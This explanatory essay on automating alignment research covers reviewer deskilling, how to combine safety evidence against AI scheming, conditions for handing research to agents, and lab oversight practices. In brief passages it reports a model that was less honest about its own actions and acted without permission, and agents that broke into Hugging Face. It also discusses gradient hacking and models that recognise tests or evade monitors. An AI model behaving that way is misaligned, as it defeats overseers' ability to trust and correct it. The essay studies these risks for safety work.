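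*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), a Norwegian trial, found no clear loss of skill among 13 endoscopists over 5,013 colonoscopies. Each worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The trial counted examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm, a measure that needs no laboratory test.

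| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced (more than 1,000 earlier colonoscopies) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced (100 to 1,000) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group's rate after AI differed significantly from its rate before. Six of the 13 doctors got worse, five got better and two stayed the same. The trial could still have missed a real loss, since the experienced group's final rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 23% to 31%. The less experienced doctors were also still learning, and improvement over the average of 17 months between their first and last phases could have hidden a loss. Three of them did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase.

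Both studies could be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI in some examinations when the researchers measured their work without it, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may fade once doctors stop using AI. They also cite an eye-tracking study in which doctors' eyes travelled less when they used the software, so the Polish doctors may have kept searching less when they worked without it. Alternatively, the experienced Norwegians, who gained nothing measurable from the software, may never have relied on it.

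A reviewer who uses AI on most papers and occasionally judges one alone is more like the Polish doctors than the Norwegian ones.

### People who use AI while learning

Newer researchers risk never acquiring the skill at all. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) ran a randomised trial with 52 programmers who had never used Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. Participants had up to 35 minutes for two tasks. Half could ask a GPT-4o assistant, which could write the complete solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

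The AI group scored 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz and did not finish significantly faster. (Shen and Tamkin give the gap as 17%, although 4.15 out of 27 is about 15%.) The gap was widest on debugging questions, which test whether someone can find and explain an error. The typical programmer ran into three errors in the group without AI and one in the AI group, and Shen and Tamkin think the group without AI learned to debug by resolving those errors themselves. The trial therefore gives evidence for much of the causal chain from less practice to weaker error-finding, though the breakdown by question type was exploratory.

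Quiz scores varied with how people used the assistant. The four who delegated all the coding averaged 39%, and the four who kept asking the AI to debug or verify their code averaged 24%. Seven others, who asked only conceptual questions and fixed their own errors, averaged 65%. These groups are tiny, and people chose their own approach, so the better programmers may have done more themselves.

In *How does AI impact skill formation?*, Goedecke points out that many participants retyped the AI's code by hand, which hid a speed-up of about 25% among the rest. He adds that people who learn less per task may still learn more overall if they do more tasks. Someone who learns 75% as much per task breaks even by doing a third more tasks. But he suspects that nothing replaces working through code by hand, and a one-hour trial can't settle the question. He also objects that GPT-4o was an old model.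 A better one might have widened the gap in learning, since Shen and Tamkin expect agents that need less human participation to have at least as large an effect.

AI can also reduce performance on things people already know. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomised experiments with 1,222 people. In two of them, people solved fraction problems, some with help from a version of GPT-5 that had the answers. The AI group then lost access to it without warning, and everyone tried three more problems. In the first experiment, the AI group solved 57% of these and the control group 74%, but the rule for excluding weak participants had probably kept more of them in the AI group. The second experiment fixed this with a test beforehand, and the gap shrank, with the AI group solving 71% and the control group 77%.

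In the second experiment, people who had mainly asked the AI for answers solved 65% of the final problems, compared with 76% for those who had asked for hints. Again, participants chose how to use the AI. The 37 people who had access to it but reported not using it solved 89%, well above the control group, which had no access. Some of these differences must therefore come from the people themselves. The sessions also lasted only about 15 minutes and correct answers earned nothing extra, so some participants may have lost patience rather than ability.

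Liu and colleagues also summarise *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, a 2025 trial by Bastani and colleagues. High school pupils who practised mathematics with GPT-4 later did worse without it, though a version designed to guide them through problems partly reduced the harm. *Studying the effect of AI Code Generators on Supporting Novice Learners*, a 2023 experiment, found that beginners who had learned with an AI code generator did no worse without it a week later. How people use AI may explain some of the disagreement, but the studies also differ in subjects, tools and tests.

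Brain recordings add little to the evidence. *A Narrow Review of the Research on AI's Negative Impacts*, by alexbaxter1, describes a 2025 MIT preprint by Kosmyna and colleagues that found weaker brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with AI, most of whom could not quote accurately from their own essays. The sample was small, and brain activity during essay writing is very indirect evidence about whether someone can spot a flawed experiment.

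### No measurements of AI researchers

No published study appears to have measured whether AI researchers, or alignment researchers in particular, get worse at judging work after relying on AI. *Position: AI Agents in Scientific Teams Should Be Studied as Human-Agent Systems* (2026) warns about deskilling in scientists, but its evidence that AI reduces understanding comes from Shen and Tamkin's trial of programmers. *Are Researchers Being Replaced by Artificial Intelligence?* (2026) predicts, but does not show, that automating the early stages of research could leave newcomers unable to spot technical errors.

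*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) offers a reason for the gap. Usage data show what very large numbers of people do with AI but not what they learn, and controlled studies can measure learning only on a small scale. A laboratory could test its own reviewers without AI, both before and after they come to depend on agents. Where agents already do much of the work, it may be too late to get a clean baseline.

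Asking reviewers whether they still understand the work would be a poor substitute. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) cites controlled experiments in which people scored better on logic problems with ChatGPT but overestimated their performance. Messeri and Crockett, whose work *When disclosure rules are not enough* (2026) discusses, warn that scientists who use AI may develop "illusions of understanding", believing they understand more than they do.

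### The Cognitive Integrity Threshold

Reviewers don't need every skill of the people who used to do the work by hand. In February 2026, Lin, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Human-Centric AI Requires a Minimum Viable Level of Human Understanding*, proposed a minimum that they call the Cognitive Integrity Threshold. It is the least understanding of a task that a person in a given role must retain for their oversight of an AI to be meaningful. Someone above the threshold can do three things without help:

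- verify an output, by finding unsupported steps and contradictions instead of asking whether it sounds plausible
- reconstruct the reasoning under time pressure, without the AI's summary
- recognise when evidence is missing or the risk is too high, and stop or ask for help

Strength in one of these can't make up for weakness in another. If V, R and B are a person's unaided scores for verification, reconstruction and recognising limits, the condition can be written as

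V ≥ v, R ≥ r and B ≥ b,

where v, r and b are the minimum scores for the job. If each minimum is 60, a reviewer who scores 90, 90 and 20 fails, despite an average of 67.

In the honesty test example, a reviewer above the threshold would notice the missing control. They could explain, without asking the agent, why catching lies about history might or might not help catch lies about a model's intentions. They would also refuse to approve the claim about the laboratory's next model without more evidence. They would not need to know how to write the training code.

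Lin and colleagues suggest measuring these abilities with tests taken without AI help. Programmers could diagnose planted bugs, and doctors could review patient charts that contain deliberate errors. These tests closely resemble the planted-flaw tests for research reviewers, so a laboratory could measure at least part of V. But Lin and colleagues present no data and propose no values for the minimum scores.

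A laboratory could look for a minimum by giving the same altered papers to reviewers with a wide range of unaided scores, letting them use their usual AI tools, and checking whether there is a score below which they stop catching serious flaws. There may not be one. Lin and colleagues expect oversight to collapse suddenly, because AI makes up for a person's missing understanding until something unusual happens. This could explain why a failure would come as a surprise, but the reviewers' skill might still decline gradually. The laboratory would then have to choose a minimum based on how many missed flaws it could accept. As with planted flaws, the laboratory also couldn't score verification on questions where nobody knows the right answer.

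### Why this differs from mental arithmetic

Perhaps reviewers could lose the ability to read experimental logs with little harm, much as calculators have probably made many people worse at long division and few of them mind.

*Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) replies that schools kept teaching arithmetic after calculators arrived. It accepts that society might give up a skill like driving for safety and convenience, but argues that scientists need practical knowledge of research to evaluate an AI's surprising results.

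Some research skills are like long division, in that people lose little by forgetting them once a reliable tool can do the work. A reviewer who can no longer check a long proof by hand loses little if a reliable proof-checking program can do it. Shen and Tamkin expect remembering the exact syntax of a programming language to matter less, and Lin and colleagues don't require it. People can establish that these tools work without using the skill they have lost. For example, a manufacturer can test a calculator on sums with known answers and expect it to handle similar sums correctly later.

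The comparison fails when the skill reviewers are losing is the one they need to check the work. If they can no longer tell whether an experiment supports its conclusion, they won't notice when an agent gets this wrong, and hard-to-supervise tasks have no answer key that would reveal the error. Better AI doesn't necessarily help because, as Lin and colleagues point out, an AI that makes fewer mistakes gives people fewer chances to practise finding them.

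AI could eventually become so reliable that human review catches almost nothing, and keeping reviewers in practice would then be a poor use of their time. But a laboratory would need good evidence that AI had become that reliable. For fuzzy judgements about safety, much of that evidence would have to come from people who could still judge the work.

Reviewers may also struggle to keep their ability to judge research if they give up all of the work that builds that ability. If Shen and Tamkin are right, the programmers learned to find errors largely by making their own.

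### Measures that might preserve skill

Researchers have proposed several ways to keep people in practice. None has been shown to preserve the judgement of AI researchers, and each does little or nothing against at least one kind of enfeeblement.

| Measure | Fading skill | Too little time | Work too hard to check unaided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging before seeing the AI's verdict | Adds practice to each review | Slows each review | No direct help |
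| Regular research without AI | Practises the whole task | Takes time from reviewing | No direct help |
| Drills on past projects | Practises finding serious errors | Takes some time from reviewing | No direct help |
| Rotation between research and review | Restores hands-on work for a period | Helps only if more people can review | No direct help |
| Teaching newcomers to work by hand | Builds skill they would otherwise lack | Adds reviewers eventually | No direct help |

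Judging first is the easiest practice to add to existing work. Lin and colleagues suggest asking people for their assumptions and expected results before the AI gives its answer. They cite a 2021 experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, which found that interfaces designed to make people think first can reduce overreliance on AI. The experiment studied decisions made with AI present, so it doesn't show whether judging first preserves skill months later. The practice can also become a formality if reviewers type a generic sentence to unlock the AI's answer. To prevent this, Lin and colleagues would ask for a first judgement only when the work is new, uncertain or high-stakes.

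The Polish study gives some reason to doubt that regular unaided research would stop skill from fading. Its 19 endoscopists did 648 examinations without AI in the three months after the software was introduced, or about 34 each, and their detection rate still fell. If AI caused the fall, this much unaided work was not enough to prevent it. The Norwegian results suggest that longer periods without AI might work better, but nobody seems to have compared the two schedules.

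A laboratory would also have to make sure that people doing unaided work did not use AI. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot study, 35% of the participants assigned to work without AI used it anyway. In the second, about 25% did so despite explicit warnings. Shen and Tamkin switched to another recruitment platform and used screen recordings to check for AI use.

Airline pilots practise manual flying and emergencies in simulators, where a mistake harms nobody. Research reviewers could practise on old projects in which someone eventually found a serious error. Because the outcome is known, the reviewers would get clear feedback. These drills would probably have to be frequent, because in the trial of medical reviewers the benefit of training was no longer apparent after six months.

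With rotation, a researcher might spend several months running experiments by hand before returning to review. No one appears to have tested this directly with research reviewers. The Norwegian trial is the nearest comparison, since its doctors spent one period with AI and the next without it. It found no clear loss of skill, but no group kept using AI throughout, so it can't show that the break protected anyone's skill.

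### Training people who never did the work by hand

Newcomers who have only supervised agents may never have learned what a sound experiment looks like, unlike experienced reviewers whose skill has faded. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* recommends that students run experiments and reproduce known results even when a model has predicted the outcome correctly. In alignment research, a trainee could rebuild a published honesty test, run it, and explain every result before using an agent on a new project.

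Newcomers may not need to avoid AI. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach et al., 2025) reported that endoscopists who trained with AI went on to have better quality scores than those who trained conventionally. The study was retrospective and covered only six endoscopists. Together with the evidence on programmers who asked conceptual questions, it suggests that AI can support learning when it doesn't replace the part of the task that the trainee needs to practise.

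A laboratory can't judge how much a trainee has learned by looking at their AI-assisted work, because two people can submit equally good work after learning very different amounts. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) looked for signs of such differences in learning among 10,419 users of Codeforces, a competitive programming website, between 2018 and 2025. A practice style associated with AI use was correlated with slower skill growth among most users, but not among those linked to elite contest teams. Among recent users who reached one of the top contests, those who shifted more towards this style tended to perform better without AI.

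One explanation is that contests without AI select people who used it to learn and exclude those who used it instead of learning. The data are correlational, and elite competitors may differ in many other ways. Still, it makes sense to assess people without AI before letting them approve research. Lin and colleagues similarly want institutions to decide which abilities people must demonstrate before taking responsibility for oversight.

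### When practice is the wrong remedy

Practice takes time that an overloaded reviewer doesn't have. Goedecke suggests that software engineers may one day need to spend 20% of their time studying code by hand. Suppose a reviewer works 40 hours a week and spends two hours on each paper. Setting aside 20% of the week for practice would cut the number of papers they review from 20 to 16. To catch as many flaws as before, they would have to raise their catch rate by a quarter, for example from 40% to 50%. If 20 papers still arrived each week, four would go unread.

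A laboratory that wants its reviewers to practise therefore has to add reviewers or accept fewer papers. Otherwise reviewers will have good reason to skip the practice or rush their reviews. Lin and colleagues recommend counting time spent checking and reconstructing work as part of good performance, since people rewarded only for speed will treat the checks as a formality.

When even a well-practised person could not check the work unaided, Lin and colleagues propose redesigning the process so that people can follow it, narrowing what the individual reviewer has to judge, or moving responsibility to a team that can judge the work. They object to keeping a person in the process mainly to take the blame.

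Skilled reviewers would still be useful if the laboratory turned to debate or split the question into smaller ones, because someone has to judge the parts.

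## Combining results into a safety judgement and deciding what to hand over

The laboratory has to combine a paper that survives review with many other pieces of evidence about the model into an overall safety assessment, then decide whether to release the model. Bowkis and colleagues expect an early assessment to rely on many experiments in which the model behaved well across a range of settings, supplemented by evidence about its internal workings. People would judge how relevant each result is to scheming, then how much the combined results should change their estimate.

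An assessment can be a safety case, a risk report or simply one person's opinion. The safety case is the most formal of these and comes from safety-critical industries. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines it as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Any of these assessments can be badly wrong even if every paper it draws on is right.

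### Ten sound papers with one shared assumption

Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each offer evidence that the next model is not scheming. If all ten assume the same theory of how agents behave, a laboratory that treats them as independent will be too confident. Bowkis and colleagues give no figures, but invented ones show how large the error can be.

Suppose the laboratory starts with a 20% chance that the model is scheming, which is odds of 1 to 4. Each paper reports a reassuring result. Such a result has a probability of 0.8 if the model is safe and 0.4 if it is scheming, so each paper halves the odds of scheming. Ten papers divide them by 1,024:

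(0.2 / 0.8) × (0.4 / 0.8)¹⁰ ≈ 0.00024

The chance of scheming appears to be about 0.02%, or 1 in 4,100.

Now suppose that all ten papers rest on one assumption that is 80% likely to hold. If it fails, the tests can't tell a scheming model from a safe one, and a reassuring result has a probability of 0.8 either way. A safe model then produces ten reassuring results with probability 0.8¹⁰, or about 0.107, whether or not the assumption holds. For a scheming model, the probability is

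0.8 × 0.4¹⁰ + 0.2 × 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.0001 + 0.0215 = 0.0216.

A scheming model is therefore about a fifth as likely as a safe one to produce ten reassuring results. The odds of scheming fall from 0.25 to about 0.05, which is a probability of about 4.8%, nearly 200 times the first answer.

| Number of reassuring papers | Chance of scheming if the papers are independent | Chance of scheming if they share the assumption |
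|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.1% | 13.0% |
| 3 | 3.0% | 7.0% |
| 5 | 0.8% | 5.3% |
| 10 | 0.02% | 4.8% |
| 100 | Almost zero | 4.8% |

More papers of the same kind barely help, because they can't rule out that the assumption is false and the model is scheming. Ten reassuring results in a row slightly raise the chance that the assumption is false, from 20% to about 24%, because tests that can't detect scheming would tend to produce such results.

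Each paper might honestly state that its assumption has only an 80% chance of being true. A reader who discounted every paper for this, but treated the ten doubts as unrelated, would arrive at 0.15%, still about 30 times too low. A reviewer checking papers one at a time wouldn't see the mistake, because it lies in how the results are combined.

Papers can share more than a theory. Bowkis and colleagues list shared agent training, shared reviewer biases, and shared methods. Some links are easy to spot, such as two papers using the same technique, but comparing papers in pairs won't find them all. Suppose someone tosses two fair coins and records how each one lands and whether they match. Knowing one of these three facts doesn't help predict either of the others, but knowing any two determines the third. Groups of papers can depend on each other in the same way.

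The links can also change suddenly. Some researchers worry about gradient hacking, in which a model deliberately influences how training changes it. If a new model learned to do this, every paper that relied on models being unable to do it would fail at the same time.

### Ways to handle shared assumptions

One remedy is to draw the dependencies as a Bayesian belief network. Bowkis and colleagues point out that safety-case researchers have proposed these networks for this purpose. Each uncertain claim is a point, with arrows to whatever depends on it. For the ten papers, arrows would run to every result from two points, "the model is scheming" and "the shared assumption holds". The network would then do the calculation above.

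Drawing it forces the team to write the assumption down and give it a probability, but that probability largely determines the answer. The chance of scheming would be 1.3% if the team thought the assumption 95% likely to hold, and 9.1% if they thought it 60% likely. Reasonable experts could differ by that much, and the ten papers offer almost no evidence about who is right. The team also can't draw an arrow for a dependency that nobody has noticed.

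A laboratory can instead look for evidence that rests on different assumptions. If five of the ten papers relied on one assumption and the other five on an unrelated one, and each assumption was 80% likely to hold, the chance of scheming would fall from 4.8% to about 1.2%. Dividing the evidence this way requires no extra papers and lowers the chance roughly as much as becoming 95% sure of the single assumption would.

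It's hard to know that two assumptions are unrelated, though. A laboratory might support its honesty test with a detector that reads the model's internal activity. A model that recognised the test might fool it but not the detector. But if the researchers developed both methods on the same small model trained to lie, both could fail on the next model, which may lie differently.

The third approach is to rely on fewer papers. An agent could pick the most important ones, but the laboratory would then have to trust its choice. Bowkis and colleagues suggest having an agent write what they call a compactification, a few new pieces of research that capture the lessons of the whole collection. A separate agent would read only these and try to predict the conclusions of the original papers. The compactification would be scored by how accurate those predictions are, and developers could train agents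 to raise that score. Reviewers would have much less to read and fewer links to trace.

Bowkis and colleagues present this as an idea for future research and report no results. The score would also measure only how faithfully the short version represents the long one. Ten papers that share a false assumption should be easy to condense, because a reader who learned the assumption could predict all ten conclusions. A compactification could still help if it stated that assumption, since reviewers could then focus on testing it. But the proposed score would reward stating it only if the second agent needed it to make its predictions.

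Existing forms of scalable oversight don't solve the problem either. Debate treats a claim as a chain of deductions in which one faulty step is enough to reject it. But the parts of a safety assessment are probabilities that depend on one another, and Bowkis and colleagues know of no method that recombines them satisfactorily. They suggest testing whether agents can forecast sets of related events. The outcomes would eventually show which agents combined the evidence well. Success would be encouraging, but forecasters learn by seeing outcomes often, and a laboratory can't learn about catastrophes that way.

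### When people could stop checking

A reassuring assessment may lead a laboratory to give agents more of the next round of research. At some point this becomes hand-off, which Carlsmith distinguishes from automation. He adds that even agents well beyond human ability might still need people to keep the research safe, and a laboratory would have to weigh the safety people add against the speed it loses by keeping them involved.

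Joshua Clymer, an AI safety researcher, proposed conditions for hand-off in 2025. He considers that it has happened once agents do most of a company's AI software research and human oversight has little effect on safety, even if someone still clicks "approve" on every deployment. He argues that handing over makes things safer if the agents are

- more capable than the people they replace at everything the task requires
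- more trustworthy than those people, which mainly means that they are about as safe as they appear in tests.

The test compares an agent with human overseers, who also make mistakes and leak secrets, so the agent could pass even if the overall risk remained high.

Clymer expects the agents' capability to be fairly easy to establish. Staff could work with the agents for months, question them, and test whether agents trained without a recent year of research could rediscover its results. This seems too optimistic for hard-to-supervise tasks, because rediscovery tests cover only questions that somebody has since answered, and staff who can't recognise slop can't judge the agents by working with them.

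Clymer considers trust harder to verify, but offers several arguments that agents can be trusted. Agents that are not faking good behaviour should behave on real work much as they do in tests that resemble it. Agents could also monitor one another, so that several would have to misbehave at once to cause harm, or developers could reward them for catching each other. These arguments are weaker if the agents tend to fail together. For example, he describes a single philosophical idea that spreads through copies of one model and changes their values, which a human overseer might have noticed. His case for lasting safety therefore requires that agents be no more likely to go wrong together than a person and an agent would be.

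Clymer also argues that supervised agents may already have done so much research on whether to hand over that further work would change little. People would sample the records, ask whether the agents had considered a particular objection, and find that they had. Clymer says this works only if people can verify the research piece by piece. The ten papers would pass such a check, because each is sound and the error appears only when someone combines them.

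Eliezer Yudkowsky, commenting on Clymer's post about these conditions, *How might we safely pass the buck to AI*, asked how people who can't tell good alignment arguments from bad ones could be justified in trusting an AI's arguments. He imagined a foundation whose judges always give the prize to reassuring essays, and asked how it could use their verdicts to train an AI that would call the foundation's own forecasts groundless.

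Clymer replied by proposing a series of small steps, in which an AI that faithfully simulates an expert working for three months builds one that simulates six months of work, and so on up to decades. He argued that because each step is small, the main thing to check is whether the next simulation is faking its good behaviour. One critic answered that many short efforts in parallel can't replace one long line of thought. Another asked what developers would do if they found signs of scheming, since training the signs away might only hide the scheming. A third suggested using a scheming detector only to accept or reject models trained in other ways, which should make it lose reliability more slowly.

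Clymer then said the chain was only an illustration. He expects developers to train agents mostly on tasks with checkable answers, with some scalable oversight at the end. His answer to Yudkowsky therefore depends on good judgement carrying over from checkable tasks to tasks people can't check.

Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* treats hand-off as a matter of degree. A laboratory could defer to agents on some tasks and keep people in charge of others, such as strategy. For full deference, the agents would have to remain open to correction and shutdown, do good work on problems that nobody can check, and make sensible strategic choices. Its author hopes that agents that start out good enough will make their successors better aligned and wiser, and is fairly confident that something like this can happen but unsure how hard it is to reach that starting point.

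The post is also more cautious than Clymer about testing. Its author thinks behavioural tests can help developers improve their agents but doesn't expect them to give high assurance, because tests would be smaller than real projects, which might use hundreds of thousands of copies for months. Some important actions, such as building a smarter AI, are also too risky to try out. The author guesses that, given a good start, the agents would have a better than 90% chance of managing the risks with about a month's lead over outside threats. Most of the difficulty is getting that good start, and the post warns that doing the tests in a few months would probably be "a huge mess".

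### How laboratories decide now

Bowkis and colleagues cite a staff survey as informal evidence. It comes from the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, the report Anthropic published with the model. Survey answers can share an assumption, just as papers can. If 20 colleagues have read the same internal reports and used the same model, their agreement may provide little more evidence than one careful answer.

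OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) sets out the company's formal procedure. An advisory group of company leaders recommends safeguards, senior management accepts or rejects the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decisions. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The following month, Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company was tightening its standards. OpenAI also held back its largest planned training run while it gathered "more evidence of alignment", according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026).

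On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns from rewards. Ideally these would be full safety cases, though the company calls that an "aspirational north star" and doubts that safety cases for AI can yet be as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

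IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a Chinese news report on OpenAI's guidelines, reports that several senior people would review each safety case, including a research leader, the head of safety and the chief scientist. Any one of them could veto the training run. Managers responsible for the run would answer for the safety case in their performance reviews. The run would pause automatically if nobody acknowledged a high-priority alert in time.

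These rules would make approval harder to obtain by default, but several vetoes protect against a bad argument only if the reviewers don't all miss the same flaw. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* adds that the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the use or release of the finished model. The guidelines also recommend tracking whether models recognise that they are being tested, and setting limits beyond which work must stop. This rule is useful for combining evidence because a model that recognises tests could undermine many results at once.

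By November, OpenAI had put some of this into practice. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says a model needs a safety review before it moves from research to internal use or from internal use to release. The advisory group "may" take part in these decisions, which leaves open how often it does. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* reports that every research job in which a model acts as an agent now needs an approved safety justification, and that OpenAI can stop a job within 35 seconds.

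OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model did worse than its predecessor on alignment tests. Citing press reports, Zvi writes in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* that the model was less honest about what it had done and went ahead with tasks without asking permission. The cancellation is good evidence that a bad score can stop a release. Good scores are harder to interpret, and Bowkis and colleagues expect the dangerous mistakes to occur there.

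### Outside evaluators

Outsiders might notice assumptions that a company's own staff all share. After Anthropic promised to bring in independent evaluators with employee-level access, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged on 12 September to do the same. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger Zvi welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that the terms fall well short of the pledge. The projects are short, the evaluators can't read the company's Slack messages, and none of them will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments.

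METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including failures that OpenAI's own tests missed. Transluce will spend six weeks on the quality and coverage of the alignment tests. Goodfire will study what happens inside models, mainly for OpenAI's researchers. Apollo Research will have six people at OpenAI for four months and publish two reports. OpenAI can remove confidential details from the reports, but it can't remove material just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the cuts affect its conclusions.

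Apollo will examine four claims:

- training did not reward models for subverting their developers' intentions
- strong tests do not provoke subversion
- models have not attempted it during internal use
- monitors could detect the reasoning behind it

The four claims are not independent. If the last one is false, finding no subversion in tests or internal use is much weaker evidence, because the monitors might have missed it. Counting the claims as four separate reassurances would repeat the mistake in the ten-paper example. Apollo's work on the last claim could therefore be more useful than many further tests of the second and third.

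### Reasons to stop delegating

In September, OpenAI said that nobody should pursue fully autonomous self-improvement of AI until it can be done safely and people can keep control, according to Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules*. On 1 December, InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reported a proposal by Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, to limit how far AI may exceed human abilities. Companies would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before crossing each limit. Altman and Brockman argue that people could lose control of even a perfectly aligned system if its abilities far exceeded human understanding.

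The proposal would define the limits partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. OpenAI's chief scientist accepts that perplexity figures are hard to compare between companies and don't capture gains from step-by-step reasoning. The figures also don't measure whether reviewers can still judge the model's research, and reviewers could lose that ability long before the model reached a limit.

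No laboratory appears to have published a rule that ties delegation to how well its reviewers perform. *Preparing for Automated Alignment* comes closest, proposing to treat missed flaws as an early warning and to set a threshold shortly before hand-off. The following signs are inferences from the evidence on review.

A sustained fall in the share of deliberately planted flaws that reviewers catch is the most direct reason not to delegate more work. If 30 of every 100 papers have a serious flaw and reviewers approve all the sound ones, a fall in the catch rate from 70% to 40% raises the flawed share of approved papers from 11% to 20%. Every approved paper should then count for less in the safety assessment, and delegating more work would add papers that deserve less trust.

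A laboratory should also stop if its estimate depends on one assumption that nobody can test. It can check this by recalculating the risk as if the assumption were false. In the ten-paper example, the chance of scheming would return to 20%, because the papers would then provide no evidence. If the laboratory would not release a model with that level of risk, its decision to release depends on the assumption, however many papers support release.

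More visible failures than the assessments predicted are another warning. If a laboratory gave each of ten models an independent 1% chance of some serious misbehaviour and two of them misbehaved, either the estimates were too low or something with only about a 0.4% chance had happened. A clean record would prove much less, since successful scheming would leave no visible failure.

The last sign is that reviewers can no longer explain the assessment without the agent's summary, or that no human has read a growing share of the papers in it. Borrowing from OpenAI's rule for unanswered alerts, a laboratory could leave each paper out of the assessment until a person has reviewed it, so that a backlog would delay the release instead of weakening the checks.

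After stopping, the laboratory could still leave crisp tasks to agents and return to people only the judgements on which the agents' performance had slipped. It should set these limits in advance and have someone outside the research team enforce them, as with the rules for ending a single project.
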